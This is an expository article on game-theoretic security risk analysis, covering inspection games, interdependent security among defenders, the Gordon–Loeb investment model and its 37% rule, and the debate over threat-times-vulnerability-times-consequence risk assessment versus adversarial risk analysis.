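# Game theory for security risk analysis and investment in networked systems

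## The decisions, the players and the basic ideas

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In security, it helps an organisation decide how much to spend on protection, where to put that protection, and what to do when other people's weaknesses are part of its own risk. Burglars, hackers and smugglers react to precautions, unlike storms and worn-out equipment. Business partners react too, and may spend less on security once somebody else's spending protects them.

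Most of this research deals with networked systems, which are sets of computers, sites or organisations linked so that trouble in one can spread to others. On the Internet, for example, the Code Red worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about 360,000 servers in 2001. Alpcan and Başar, in *Network Security* (2010), cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars in lost productivity and clean-up costs. Air travel is a physical example. Airlines transfer checked bags to one another, so a bomb that one airline misses at check-in can explode aboard another airline's plane.

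No single owner controls the whole in either case. Alpcan and Başar point out that a network administrator has no authority outside the local domain and cannot see everything inside it, because so many programs run in the background and exchange data with distant machines. They compare the job to keeping a city safe. No city is free of crime, and the practical problem is how to use limited resources well.

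Risk is usually measured as expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 5% yearly chance of a break-in that would cost $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If an alarm system costing $60,000 a year cut the chance to 1%, expected loss would fall to $20,000 and the system would pay for itself. Both probabilities depend partly on what the organisation and its neighbours do, because a burglar can pick another door, another night or another victim. Modelling these choices as a game is a way to work out the probabilities instead of taking them as given, as this calculation does.

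### The parts of a game

A game has players, strategies and payoffs, as the survey *Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) explains. The players are the parties who make decisions, such as a company and a hacker, or two airlines. Each player's strategies are the courses of action open to it. Each player has a payoff, its benefit minus its cost, for every combination of strategies the players might choose.

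A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. When every player's choice is a best response to the rest, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and no player gains by changing only its own choice. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, $s_i^*$ for its equilibrium strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ for everybody else's. The condition is

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every strategy } s_i \text{ open to player } i.$$

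An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. For example, two neighbouring firms that both neglect their security are in equilibrium if neither would gain by improving its security alone.

In many security games, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If a guard always watches the north gate, the attacker will choose the south gate, and if the guard then moves south, the attacker will go back north. The players can instead use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. Tambe, Jain and colleagues (2012) explain in *Game Theory for Security* that guards cannot cover everything all the time, so their schedule has to be hard to predict while still favouring the most important targets. Each random draw selects a whole plan. In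 *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), for example, the defender decides which sensing actions to take on a network, and each draw selects a complete configuration, never part of one.

Nash equilibrium suits players who choose without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits first and the follower sees that commitment before choosing. The order can matter a great deal. *Information Security Games* (Galinkin, 2021) describes work by Brown and colleagues on attacks against cyber-physical systems, in which attackers had a substantial advantage whenever they moved first or at the same time as the defender. The defender is usually the leader in security models, but Manshaei and colleagues give the example of a radio jammer who leads while the user of the channel reacts.

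Models also differ in what the players know. Galinkin defines complete information as all players knowing one another's payoffs, aims and available strategies. With perfect information, they know the current state of play, such as which machines an intruder already controls. A company may have perfect but not complete information if it knows exactly which of its servers are infected but does not know what the intruder wants. The simplest models treat the whole structure of the game as common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. This is a strong assumption, and Zhu (2025) notes in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* that it may or may not hold in cybersecurity, and that a game in which all players know one another's payoffs is a poor model of deception.

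### An inspection game

In the smallest game that shows why this matters, one defender decides each day whether to inspect, and one attacker decides whether to attack. Inspecting costs the defender 2 and always catches an attack before it does harm. If an attack comes on a day without inspection, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 5. An attacker who is caught loses 5.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
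|---|---|---|
| **Defender inspects** | defender −2, attacker −5 | defender −2, attacker 0 |
| **Defender does not inspect** | defender −10, attacker +5 | defender 0, attacker 0 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the defender always inspects, the attacker stays away, so the defender stops inspecting to save the inspection cost of 2. Then the attacker attacks, and the defender starts inspecting again. In equilibrium, both players must therefore randomise, and a player is willing to do so only when both options have the same expected payoff.

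Let $p$ be the probability that the defender inspects. The attacker gains $-5p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 10p$ on average by attacking and 0 by staying away. These are equal when $p = 1/2$. Let $q$ be the probability of an attack. The defender loses 2 by inspecting, whether or not there is an attack, and $10q$ on average by not inspecting. These are equal when $q = 0.2$. In equilibrium, the defender therefore inspects half the time and the attacker attacks 20% of the time. The 20% can be either the probability that a single attacker attacks or the share of potential attackers who decide to try.

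Each player's probability depends on the other player's payoffs, not their own. The 20% attack rate is the defender's inspection cost divided by the defender's loss (2/10). The model therefore calculates the attack rate rather than taking it as an input.

An analyst who treats the attack rate as fixed can give harmful advice. Suppose last year's records show attacks on 10% of days. The expected loss without inspection is 1 a day and inspection costs 2, so the analyst recommends stopping inspections. Attackers who notice will then attack every day, and losses will rise to 10 a day. If the records show attacks on 30% of days instead, the expected loss is 3 a day and inspecting every day looks right. The attacks then stop, and the inspection budget looks wasteful when the analyst reviews the next year's records.

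*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. Deciding whether to speed when the police might be on patrol is a game, unlike deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which is a problem about probabilities. Tsebelis also concluded that when the only equilibrium is a mixed one, a heavier penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes, which many people find hard to accept.

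In the example above, if the attacker's loss when caught rises from 5 to 10, the defender inspects on only a third of days, while the attacker still attacks on 20% of days. Undetected attacks rise from 10% of days to about 13% because there are fewer inspections to stop them, and the defender's average cost stays at 2. Cutting the cost of inspection from 2 to 1 works much better, halving the attack rate to 10% and the defender's average cost to 1.

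Tsebelis's conclusion depends on each side choosing without seeing the other's choice. If the defender instead goes first and credibly announces that it will inspect on a random 51% of days, the attacker would lose slightly on average by attacking. The attacker therefore stays away, and the defender's daily cost falls from 2 to about 1. In this Stackelberg version, a heavier penalty does help the defender. With a penalty of 10, it needs to inspect only slightly more than a third of the time, which lowers its cost to roughly 0.7. The commitment is hard to make credible because each inspection looks pointless once the attacks have stopped, and a defender that skips inspections for that reason is back in the original game.

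Real inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to make over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends an early model by Melvin Dresher in which the inspectee (the party under inspection) can count the visits made so far. Suppose there are two days, one available visit, one intended violation, and a penalty equal to the reward. Using the visit on the first day leaves the second day uninspected, so von Stengel's formula puts the visit on the first day with probability 1/3 and on the second with probability 2/3.

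The inspector's probabilities in this model depend on the periods and visits remaining and on how the penalty compares with the reward. The inspector can set them without knowing how many violations the inspectee intends or has already got away with. Commitment also helps the inspector. If it can bind itself to the random schedule, the inspectee acts legally for as long as visits remain. Von Stengel calls this result "inspector leadership", following Michael Maschler's work of 1966.

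### Games among defenders

According to Manshaei and colleagues, most security games have one attacker and one defender, and many are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The inspection game is not zero-sum, because the defender loses 10 from a missed attack while the attacker gains only 5. A separate family of models has no attacker among its players, whom Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan describe in *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* as "selfish but non-malicious". These players are organisations or users who each weigh the cost of security against a risk that depends on what the others spend. Economists call this situation interdependent security, and its best-known model, by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, began with the example of airline baggage.

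The central idea is the externality, an effect of one party's choice on others that the party does not pay for or get paid for. For example, a firm that keeps its computers free of worms protects everyone it exchanges e-mail with, but they do not pay the firm for that protection.

Suppose two firms share a network and each faces an expected loss of 4. Either firm can pay 3 for protection that reduces each firm's expected loss by 2. Whatever the other firm does, a buyer pays 3 to save itself 2, so in the only Nash equilibrium neither buys and the total cost is 8. If both bought, the losses would disappear and the total cost would be 6. This is the social optimum, the set of choices that minimises the sum of all parties' losses and security spending. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost in the social optimum, here 8/6, or about 1.33. A value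 of 1 would mean that selfish choices add nothing to the total cost. The higher the value, the more a regulator, a contract or a subsidy could in principle save.

Laszka and colleagues acknowledge that the social optimum may be unfair, because it minimizes total cost regardless of who bears it. The burden happens to fall equally in the example, but where one firm is much better placed to protect the rest, the cheapest arrangement overall may have that firm paying for everyone's protection.

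Security spending can also have a negative externality, because a firm that hardens its defences may send attackers to its neighbours. Most games among defenders leave this out. They treat the attacker as a constant background threat, even though the inspection game shows the risk of assuming a fixed attack rate. The simplification is reasonable for a worm that spreads to any machine it can reach, but much less so for a thief who compares targets. Laszka and colleagues cite models that combine the two families by adding a strategic attacker to a game among many defenders, but there are few of them, partly because it is so hard to predict where an attacker will turn next.

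### Where the work came from

Inspection games are among the oldest models in the subject. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to the arms control and disarmament problems of the 1960s and follows their spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Researchers applied game theory to computer security later. Galinkin credits Syverson with the first work in this area and Hamilton and colleagues with broadening it. By 2010 there was enough material for Alpcan and Başar's textbook, which treats detecting and responding to intruders as problems of allocating limited resources. The survey by Manshaei and colleagues covers a wider range of topics, from radio jamming to cryptography.

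After the attacks of September 2001, terrorism became a major subject for risk analysts, and many of them took up game theory. In its description of Milind Tambe's 2011 textbook, *Security and Game Theory*, the University of Southern California's centre for research on the risks and economics of terrorism (CREATE) attributes the growth of the field to terrorism, drug smuggling and other crime. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview of Security Games*, Tambe also credits two decades of new algorithms, which made it possible to solve very large games and so to give practical advice about real patrols. His group's first working system, ARMOR, began randomising security at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007.

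Security economics developed alongside this work from about 2000. It began with an argument by the computer scientist Ross Anderson and others that security often fails for lack of incentives, even where the technology to prevent the failure already exists. That argument strongly influenced models of games among defenders. The field also produced the Gordon–Loeb model of 2002, a model of how much a single organisation should spend to protect a given set of information.

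## Setting one organisation's security budget

An organisation's first locks, backups and software updates usually prevent a lot of harm for little money, and later purchases prevent less. The budget problem is to decide when to stop buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, solved it for one organisation protecting one set of information, such as a customer list or a website. Their model assumes that the organisation's spending does not change the probability of an attack. This assumption can fail badly, as the inspection game showed, but it makes the problem simple enough to solve exactly. Many later models of security spending build on theirs.

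### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model starts with three numbers. The threat probability $t$ is the chance of an attack during the period, the vulnerability $v$ is the probability that an attack succeeds given the protection already in place, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a successful attack. Because the organisation cannot change $t$, Gordon and Loeb multiply it by $\lambda$ and write the loss as $L = t\lambda$. For example, a 50% chance of an attack that would cost 2,000,000 dollars if it succeeded gives $L$ = 1,000,000 dollars. The expected loss without any new spending is $vL$.

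The organisation chooses an amount $z$ to spend on extra security. The breach function $S(z,v)$ gives the probability that an attack succeeds after that investment. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

- $S(z,0) = 0$. Information that no attack can reach stays safe whatever the organisation spends.
- $S(0,v) = v$. Without new spending, vulnerability stays where it was.
- For $v$ between 0 and 1, $S$ falls as $z$ rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the dollar before. Enough money can bring $S$ as close to zero as the organisation likes, though never all the way. The function is also smooth, with a continuous second derivative.

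The investment reduces expected loss by $(v - S)L$ and costs $z$, so the organisation maximises the net benefit

$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition, where $S_z$ is the rate at which $S$ changes with spending:

$$-S_z(z^*,v)\,L = 1.$$

At the best investment $z^*$, the last dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar. If even the first dollar reduces expected loss by less than a dollar, the best investment is zero.

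This calculation treats a 1% chance of losing 100 million dollars as equivalent to a certain loss of 1 million. Gordon and Loeb think this is reasonable for most security problems but not for catastrophic losses, so they exclude national and public assets. An organisation that dislikes risk would spend more.

To get actual amounts, they chose two families of breach functions:

$$S^{I}(z,v) = \frac{v}{(\alpha z + 1)^{\beta}}, \qquad S^{II}(z,v) = v^{\alpha z + 1}.$$

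The parameters $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 1$ measure how much protection a dollar buys. The model's best-known result, which Gordon and Loeb proved for both families, is that the best investment never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss $vL$.

### A worked example

Take the first family with $\beta = 1$, $v = 0.6$, $L$ = 1,000,000 dollars and $\alpha = 0.00001$. Expected loss without new spending is 600,000. The first 100,000 of investment halves the breach probability, and 200,000 cuts it to a third. The first-order condition becomes $\alpha v L/(\alpha z + 1)^2 = 1$, so

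$$z^* = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha v L} - 1}{\alpha} = \frac{\sqrt{6} - 1}{0.00001} \approx 145{,}000.$$

| Investment | Breach probability | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.400 | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.300 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| 145,000 | 0.245 | 245,000 | 390,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.200 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.150 | 150,000 | 450,000 |
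| 500,000 | 0.100 | 100,000 | 600,000 |

The best investment is 24% of expected loss, well under the ceiling of 37%, or about 221,000. When $\beta = 1$, this share cannot exceed 25%. It can reach 30% when $\beta = 2$ and approaches 37% only as $\beta$ grows without limit.

Total cost barely changes near the optimum. Any budget between 100,000 and 200,000 keeps it within about 10,000 of the minimum, so a rough answer is good enough in this case. Large errors in either direction are expensive, however, and an organisation that spends 500,000 is no better off than one that spends nothing.

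### Why the most vulnerable assets may get less

With the first family, the best investment rises with vulnerability. In the example, it is zero up to a vulnerability of 0.1, 145,000 at 0.6 and 200,000 at 0.9. With the second family and the same $L$ and $\alpha$, the best investment is about 219,000 at a vulnerability of 0.6 but zero at 0.9.

The reason is that each 100,000 spent under the second family multiplies the breach probability by $v$. At a vulnerability of 0.6, the first 100,000 lowers the probability to 0.36 and saves 240,000 in expected loss. At 0.9, it lowers the probability only to 0.81 and saves 90,000, which is less than it costs. Spending less doesn't help either, because even the first dollar saves only 95 cents. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many people know about the sale that the news could leak from almost anywhere,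 and watching them all would cost more than it was worth.

In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson points out that when $v = 1$, Gordon and Loeb's second family keeps the breach probability at 1 no matter how much the organisation spends, and he doubts that any real threat behaves this way. He also finds that their three assumptions permit a function under which the more vulnerable of two assets ends up safer after the same investment. To rule this out, he proposes a fourth assumption, that $S$ always rises with $v$. Both of Gordon and Loeb's families satisfy it for vulnerabilities between 0 and 1, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

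*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, gives a different reason for spending less on a weak asset. In its example, a fictional appliance maker sorts its databases by value, from $20 million to $100 million, and by vulnerability, from 20% to 80%. It adds money to each group a million dollars at a time, as long as the next million reduces expected loss by at least a million. Among the databases worth $100 million, those with 60% vulnerability get $4 million and those with 80% vulnerability only $3 million. This is because the guide assumes that spending reduces vulnerability fastest where defences are weakest. The first million cuts the expected loss on the weakest databases from $80 million to $10 million, so later spending has less loss left to prevent.

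A very weak asset may deserve little money because protecting it is too expensive, or because a small amount fixes most of the problem. A manager cannot tell which case applies from the asset's vulnerability score alone. Gordon and Loeb emphasise that spending should depend on how far it would reduce expected loss.

### How far the 37% rule holds

Gordon and Loeb proved the rule for their two families and left open whether it held for every breach function that meets their assumptions. According to *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023), Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge later independently extended the rule to all log-convex breach functions. With these functions, each extra dollar cuts the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before.

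The proof takes only a few lines. Let $S^*$ be the breach probability at the best investment, and let $u = z^*/(S^*L)$ be the ratio of spending to the expected loss that remains. By the first-order condition, the last dollar lowers $S$ by $1/L$, which is a proportional cut of $1/(S^*L)$. Every earlier dollar made at least as large a proportional cut, so the whole investment must have reduced the breach probability by a factor of at least $e^u$. Therefore $v \ge S^* e^u$, and

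$$\frac{z^*}{vL} = \frac{uS^*}{v} \le u e^{-u} \le \frac{1}{e}.$$

The proof also shows how to break the rule. The percentage cuts have to grow as spending rises, which can happen even while the absolute cuts shrink. In 2006, Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, built a function of this kind:

$$S(z,v) = v\left(1 - \frac{z}{b}\right)^{k} \text{ for } z < b, \qquad S(z,v) = 0 \text{ for } z \ge b.$$

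Here $b$ is the price of removing the vulnerability completely. The best investment can be as large as $\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{k-1}$ of expected loss, which approaches 50% as $k$ falls towards 2. Gordon and Loeb's third assumption requires the breach probability to stay above zero, so Willemson reshaped the function at spending levels beyond the optimum. This left the best investment unchanged, so the rule fails within the original framework. Willemson did not prove that the best investment can never exceed 50% for other functions.

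The limit of 2 on $k$ comes only from requiring the second derivative to be continuous, and Willemson saw no good reason for that requirement. If $k$ can fall towards 1, the share approaches 100%. The function is then almost a straight line, so every dollar reduces the vulnerability by nearly the same amount until it is gone. An organisation that could remove an expected loss of 600,000 at a steady rate for 590,000 should spend nearly all of the 590,000, although it would gain only 10,000.

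When the best investment exceeds the 37% ceiling, stopping at the ceiling doesn't always add much to the total cost. Suppose $k$ is just above 2 and both $b$ and the expected loss are 600,000. The best investment is about 300,000, for a total cost of 450,000. Stopping at the ceiling would bring the total cost to about 460,000.

The rule can do more harm when security must be bought in large pieces. If replacing an obsolete system costs 300,000 and removes the whole expected loss of 600,000, the organisation should replace it. Stopping at 221,000 would buy only part of a new system and possibly no protection. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their result assumes no such fixed costs.

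Kjell Hausken had found counterexamples before Willemson by dropping the assumption of diminishing returns. One of his functions is logistic, which means that the first dollars do little, the middle ones do a lot and the last ones do little again:

$$S(z,v) = \frac{v}{1 + \gamma(e^{\phi z} - 1)}.$$

With $v = 0.6$ and $L$ = 1,000,000 again, and with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\phi = 0.00003$, the first 100,000 invested reduces expected loss by only about 96,000. The best investment is about 246,000, or 41% of expected loss, and it lowers total cost from 600,000 to about 281,000. A manager who tested each dollar separately would never start, because the first one saves only 18 cents. With a breach function like this, the organisation has to compare whole programmes, because a partial one may cost more than it saves.

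The later *Returns to information security investment* (Hausken, 2014) also allows for settings in which only substantial spending deters most attackers. *An Overview of Security Breach Probability Models* (Mazzoccoli and Naldi, 2022) reports linear, concave, convex and mixed breach functions in the literature, but few organisations know which shape describes their own defences.

The 37% rule is still useful for checking a proposal. A request to spend half the expected loss may be right, but whoever makes it should be able to explain why, for example because one large purchase removes the problem or because small purchases achieve nothing. The rule is much less useful as a target. The appliance maker's best investment, for example, is $4 million to protect databases with an expected loss of $60 million, which is less than 7%. The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business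 (2024) says there is "no silver bullet" for finding the right amount, even though it recommends the model as a framework for these decisions.

### When attacks come in clusters

Gordon and Loeb's organisation makes a single decision for a single period. Real attacks often come in bursts, for example after criminals learn of a new software flaw. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, let the organisation change its rate of spending as attacks arrive. They model the arrivals as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. In their main example, the attack rate at time $t$, in attacks per year, is

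$$r(t) = 27 + 9\sum_{\tau_i < t} e^{-15(t - \tau_i)},$$

where the $\tau_i$ are the times of earlier attacks. Each attack adds 9 to the yearly rate, and half of that increase disappears in about 17 days. With these follow-up attacks, the organisation faces about 60 attacks a year on average instead of 27.

Each attack has a 65% chance of success if the organisation buys no extra security, and each success costs $10,000 on average. Security loses value at a rate of 20% a year as technology ages. Without investment, the expected loss for the year is about $395,000. Under the best policy it falls to about $142,000, not counting the cost of the security.

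Callegaro and colleagues compared the net benefit of their policy, which reacts to bursts of attacks, with that of simpler ones. It was 15% better than the best constant rate of spending for an organisation that started with almost no security, and 2.6% better for one that started with a lot. For an organisation starting from nothing, it was also 7.6% to 11.4% better than a plan that assumed a steady 27 attacks a year. But it was only 0.04% to 0.6% better than a plan, fixed in advance, that ignored the bursts and used the correct average number of attacks, so reacting to the bursts contributes very little to the improvement.

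An organisation in this model can therefore get nearly all the benefit by estimating the average correctly and spending more at the start of the year, when the protection has longest to work. Bursts could matter more in reality. Callegaro and colleagues assume that a breach costs the same however many attacks are under way, but they acknowledge that the cost may rise with the number of attacks.

### When the attacker also invests

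The attackers in the Hawkes model do not respond to the defences. Ebel and Mitra, in a paper for the 2023 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, add an attacker who does. Their model is a Stackelberg game in which the defender spends first, and the attacker then sees how vulnerable the system is and decides how many attempts to pay for. This is a max-min problem because the defender must choose the best budget given the attacker's best response to each one.

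If an attempt costs the attacker $c$ and a successful attack is worth $G$, the attacker is deterred once vulnerability is no higher than $1 - e^{-c/G}$. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reducing vulnerability to this level the "price of deterrence". Depending on the starting vulnerability, the defender does best to pay the full price, spend less or spend nothing.

In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and is worth $70,000 to the attacker, who pays $3,500 per attempt. The attacker gives up when vulnerability falls to about 4.9%, because an attempt then earns about $3,400 on average, less than it costs. A defender who starts at 50% vulnerability does best to spend the roughly $73,000 needed to reach that level. With the same breach function and one attack that is certain to occur, the optimal investment in the Gordon–Loeb model is about $12,500.

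Part of the difference comes from repeated attempts. If the defender spent nothing, the attacker would make nearly four attempts and have a 93% chance of getting in, which raises the expected loss from $50,000 to about $93,000. But $73,000 is still 79% of the larger figure. The 37% rule fails here because returns to spending grow as the defender gets closer to the point where the attacker gives up. The best budget can also drop suddenly, from about $95,000 to nothing, once the starting vulnerability passes about 65%, because deterrence then costs more than the loss it would prevent.

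The defender in this model knows exactly what an attack costs the attacker and what it is worth to them, and a mistake about either can be expensive. If each attempt in the example really cost $1,750, spending $73,000 would no longer deter the attacker, who would make about 14 attempts and have a 50% chance of success. The defender's total expected cost would be about $123,000, compared with about $96,000 if it had spent nothing.

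## Estimating the threat when the attacker chooses

Few real defenders know as much about their attackers as Ebel and Mitra's does. Many instead ask experts how likely an attack is and put the answer into a formula:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}.$$

Threat here means the probability of an attack. The three factors are Gordon and Loeb's $t$, $v$ and $\lambda$, and their product is an expected loss.

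The formula gives an agency one scale for very different dangers. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, call the product a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and a baseline for measuring the benefit of a countermeasure. The formula belongs to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a family of methods that engineers developed for accidents such as nuclear reactor failures. In 2004, the US president ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regularly assess the threat of biological weapons. The department considered three methods and chose one based mainly on PRA.

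Numbers also prevent misunderstandings. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, had a probability of 65% in mind, but the State Department took the phrase to mean something far lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

### The dispute over the formula

Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula is a poor guide to spending. One reason is that its factors can be correlated. Suppose a warehouse guard is absent on 10% of days. A break-in succeeds with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on the others, so testers who come on random days will measure an average vulnerability of 0.18. A burglar who also comes on 10% of days, but only when the guard is away, will succeed 90% of the time. Multiplying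 the burglar's 10% attack rate by the average vulnerability gives a 1.8% daily chance of a successful break-in, a fifth of the true figure of 9%.

Cox also objected to adding up the scores of separate targets. If either of two power lines can supply a hospital, each line alone scores close to zero, though losing both would be a disaster. Above all, a high score does not show how much a given investment would reduce the risk. Cox preferred two-level models, which are Stackelberg games with the defender as leader.

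The National Research Council, which reviewed the bioterrorism assessment for DHS, made a similar criticism in 2008. It wanted the department to derive attack probabilities from terrorists' goals. Ezell and colleagues replied that a probability is always a degree of belief based on what the assessor knows. They argued that experts can estimate attack probabilities given current defences and revise them when the defences change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and judging the probability of a natural disaster or an engineering failure. Ezell and colleagues would also show decision-makers the original estimates alongside the revised ones, because terrorists may not notice a new defence.

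Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, set out to show that estimating a threat is fundamentally different when the attacker chooses which attack to make. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and so chooses the third. Any ranking the experts produced would be self-defeating in this way. A different attacker, with no idea what would work, might try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking self-fulfilling, even one drawn at random.

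Both stories require the attacker to see the ranking, so a defender could avoid the problem by keeping it secret. In Brown and Cox's main example, the problem remains even if the ranking is secret.

### What the attacker can find out

An attacker can carry out plan A or plan B, but not both. Both sides initially believe that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. Without protection, a successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split its budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Protection does not change the chance of success, which is all the attacker cares about.

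An ordinary analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B. Expected deaths are then 60,000 if the defender protects against B and 120,000 if it splits the budget, so protecting against B looks better.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the news is good and the attacker carries out B. With probability 0.4 the news is bad and the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 0.6 for B and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for A. The expected number of lives saved, compared with no protection, is

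$$\text{protect against B: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000,$$

$$\text{split the budget: } (0.6 + 0.12) \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

The ordinary analysis correctly calculates the 540,000 but wrongly omits the 120,000 expected deaths from plan A, which the attacker would never have chosen based on the defender's information.

Putting everything into protecting against B would have been right if the attacker could learn less from research. Suppose research could only move B's chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's to 0.35 or 0.25. B would still have the higher chance of success whatever the attacker learned.

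A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can research B could assign a probability $r$ to that ability. Expected deaths would be $60{,}000 + 120{,}000r$ with protection against B and $120{,}000 + 24{,}000r$ with a split budget, so splitting is better when $r$ is above 62.5%. Analysts can therefore use expert probabilities in this example, as long as they ask the experts what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox agree that analysts can model an attacker's future information, but they criticize conventional PRA for skipping this step.

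### Choosing without a single attack probability

Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can always find a credible value for something like $r$. They suggest listing all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows (they call this an uncertainty set) and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The table applies this robust choice to their example. In the last column, the attacker can research both plans and picks A if both would work.

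| Expected deaths | No useful research | Research on B only | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the budget is the robust choice because its worst result is 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker turns out to have no useful research, however, it leads to 60,000 extra expected deaths.

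The attacker's research makes attacks rarer but raises expected deaths. In the last column, the attacker learns 28% of the time that both plans would fail, and so does not attack. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest-risk case for that reason. But every attack now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker has to guess.

The quality of a robust choice depends on which attackers the defender considers. A defender that leaves out the last two columns will protect against B, while a defender that includes every conceivable attacker will spend its money on the worst one, however unlikely.

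Records of past attacks don't necessarily help. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender sees only the bottom row of this table:

| Successful attacks | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed nearly twice as often with B as with A. The defender still concludes that A is the bigger weakness, but only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. If the defender blocked A and everyone moved to B, with each kind's current success rate with B unchanged, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to about 49%.

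Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot allow for facts they do not have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They also cited an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises. The evaluator found that a naive model, based largely on whether a conflict was already under way, came close to the target of 80% accuracy but missed every new outbreak.

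The counterexamples refute the claim that attackers are no different from earthquakes, but they leave unanswered Ezell's point about scale, which also applies to the alternatives.

### Three ways to model the attacker

The disagreement is largely about whether the probability of attack should be an input to the calculation or a result of it. If it is a fixed input, the analyst needs estimates of how likely each attack and each outcome is, along with the defender's preferences, but no model of how the attacker thinks. This method assumes that the threat stays the same when the defences change, unless someone re-estimates it for each defence.

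The second approach is to calculate the threat from an equilibrium, as in the inspection game. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024), a study of hidden messages, keeps the "likelihood times impact" format of the main security standards but takes the likelihood partly from an equilibrium. For this method, the analyst needs the attacker's preferences and beliefs, and usually assumes that they are common knowledge.

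John Harsanyi's Bayesian games relax this assumption. The attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own aims and beliefs, and the defender knows only how probable each type is. These probabilities must still be common knowledge. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic because the two sides would have to reveal beliefs that they have good reason to hide.

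The third approach is adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). It advises only one side, here the defender, who treats the attacker's choice as uncertain, as in PRA, but derives the probabilities by working through the attacker's decision, as in game theory. The method doesn't assume that the attacker knows or shares the defender's beliefs.

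### Adversarial risk analysis step by step

Take a defender who moves first and an attacker who sees the defence before choosing. For each possible defence $d$, the analyst does the following:

1. Draw a set of preferences and beliefs for the attacker from probability distributions that express what the defender knows about them.
2. Find the attack that would be best for an attacker with those preferences and beliefs.
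3. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which attack $a$ comes out best is the estimated probability $p_D(a \mid d)$.

The defender then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility,

$$d^* = \arg\max_d \sum_a \psi_D(d,a)\, p_D(a \mid d),$$

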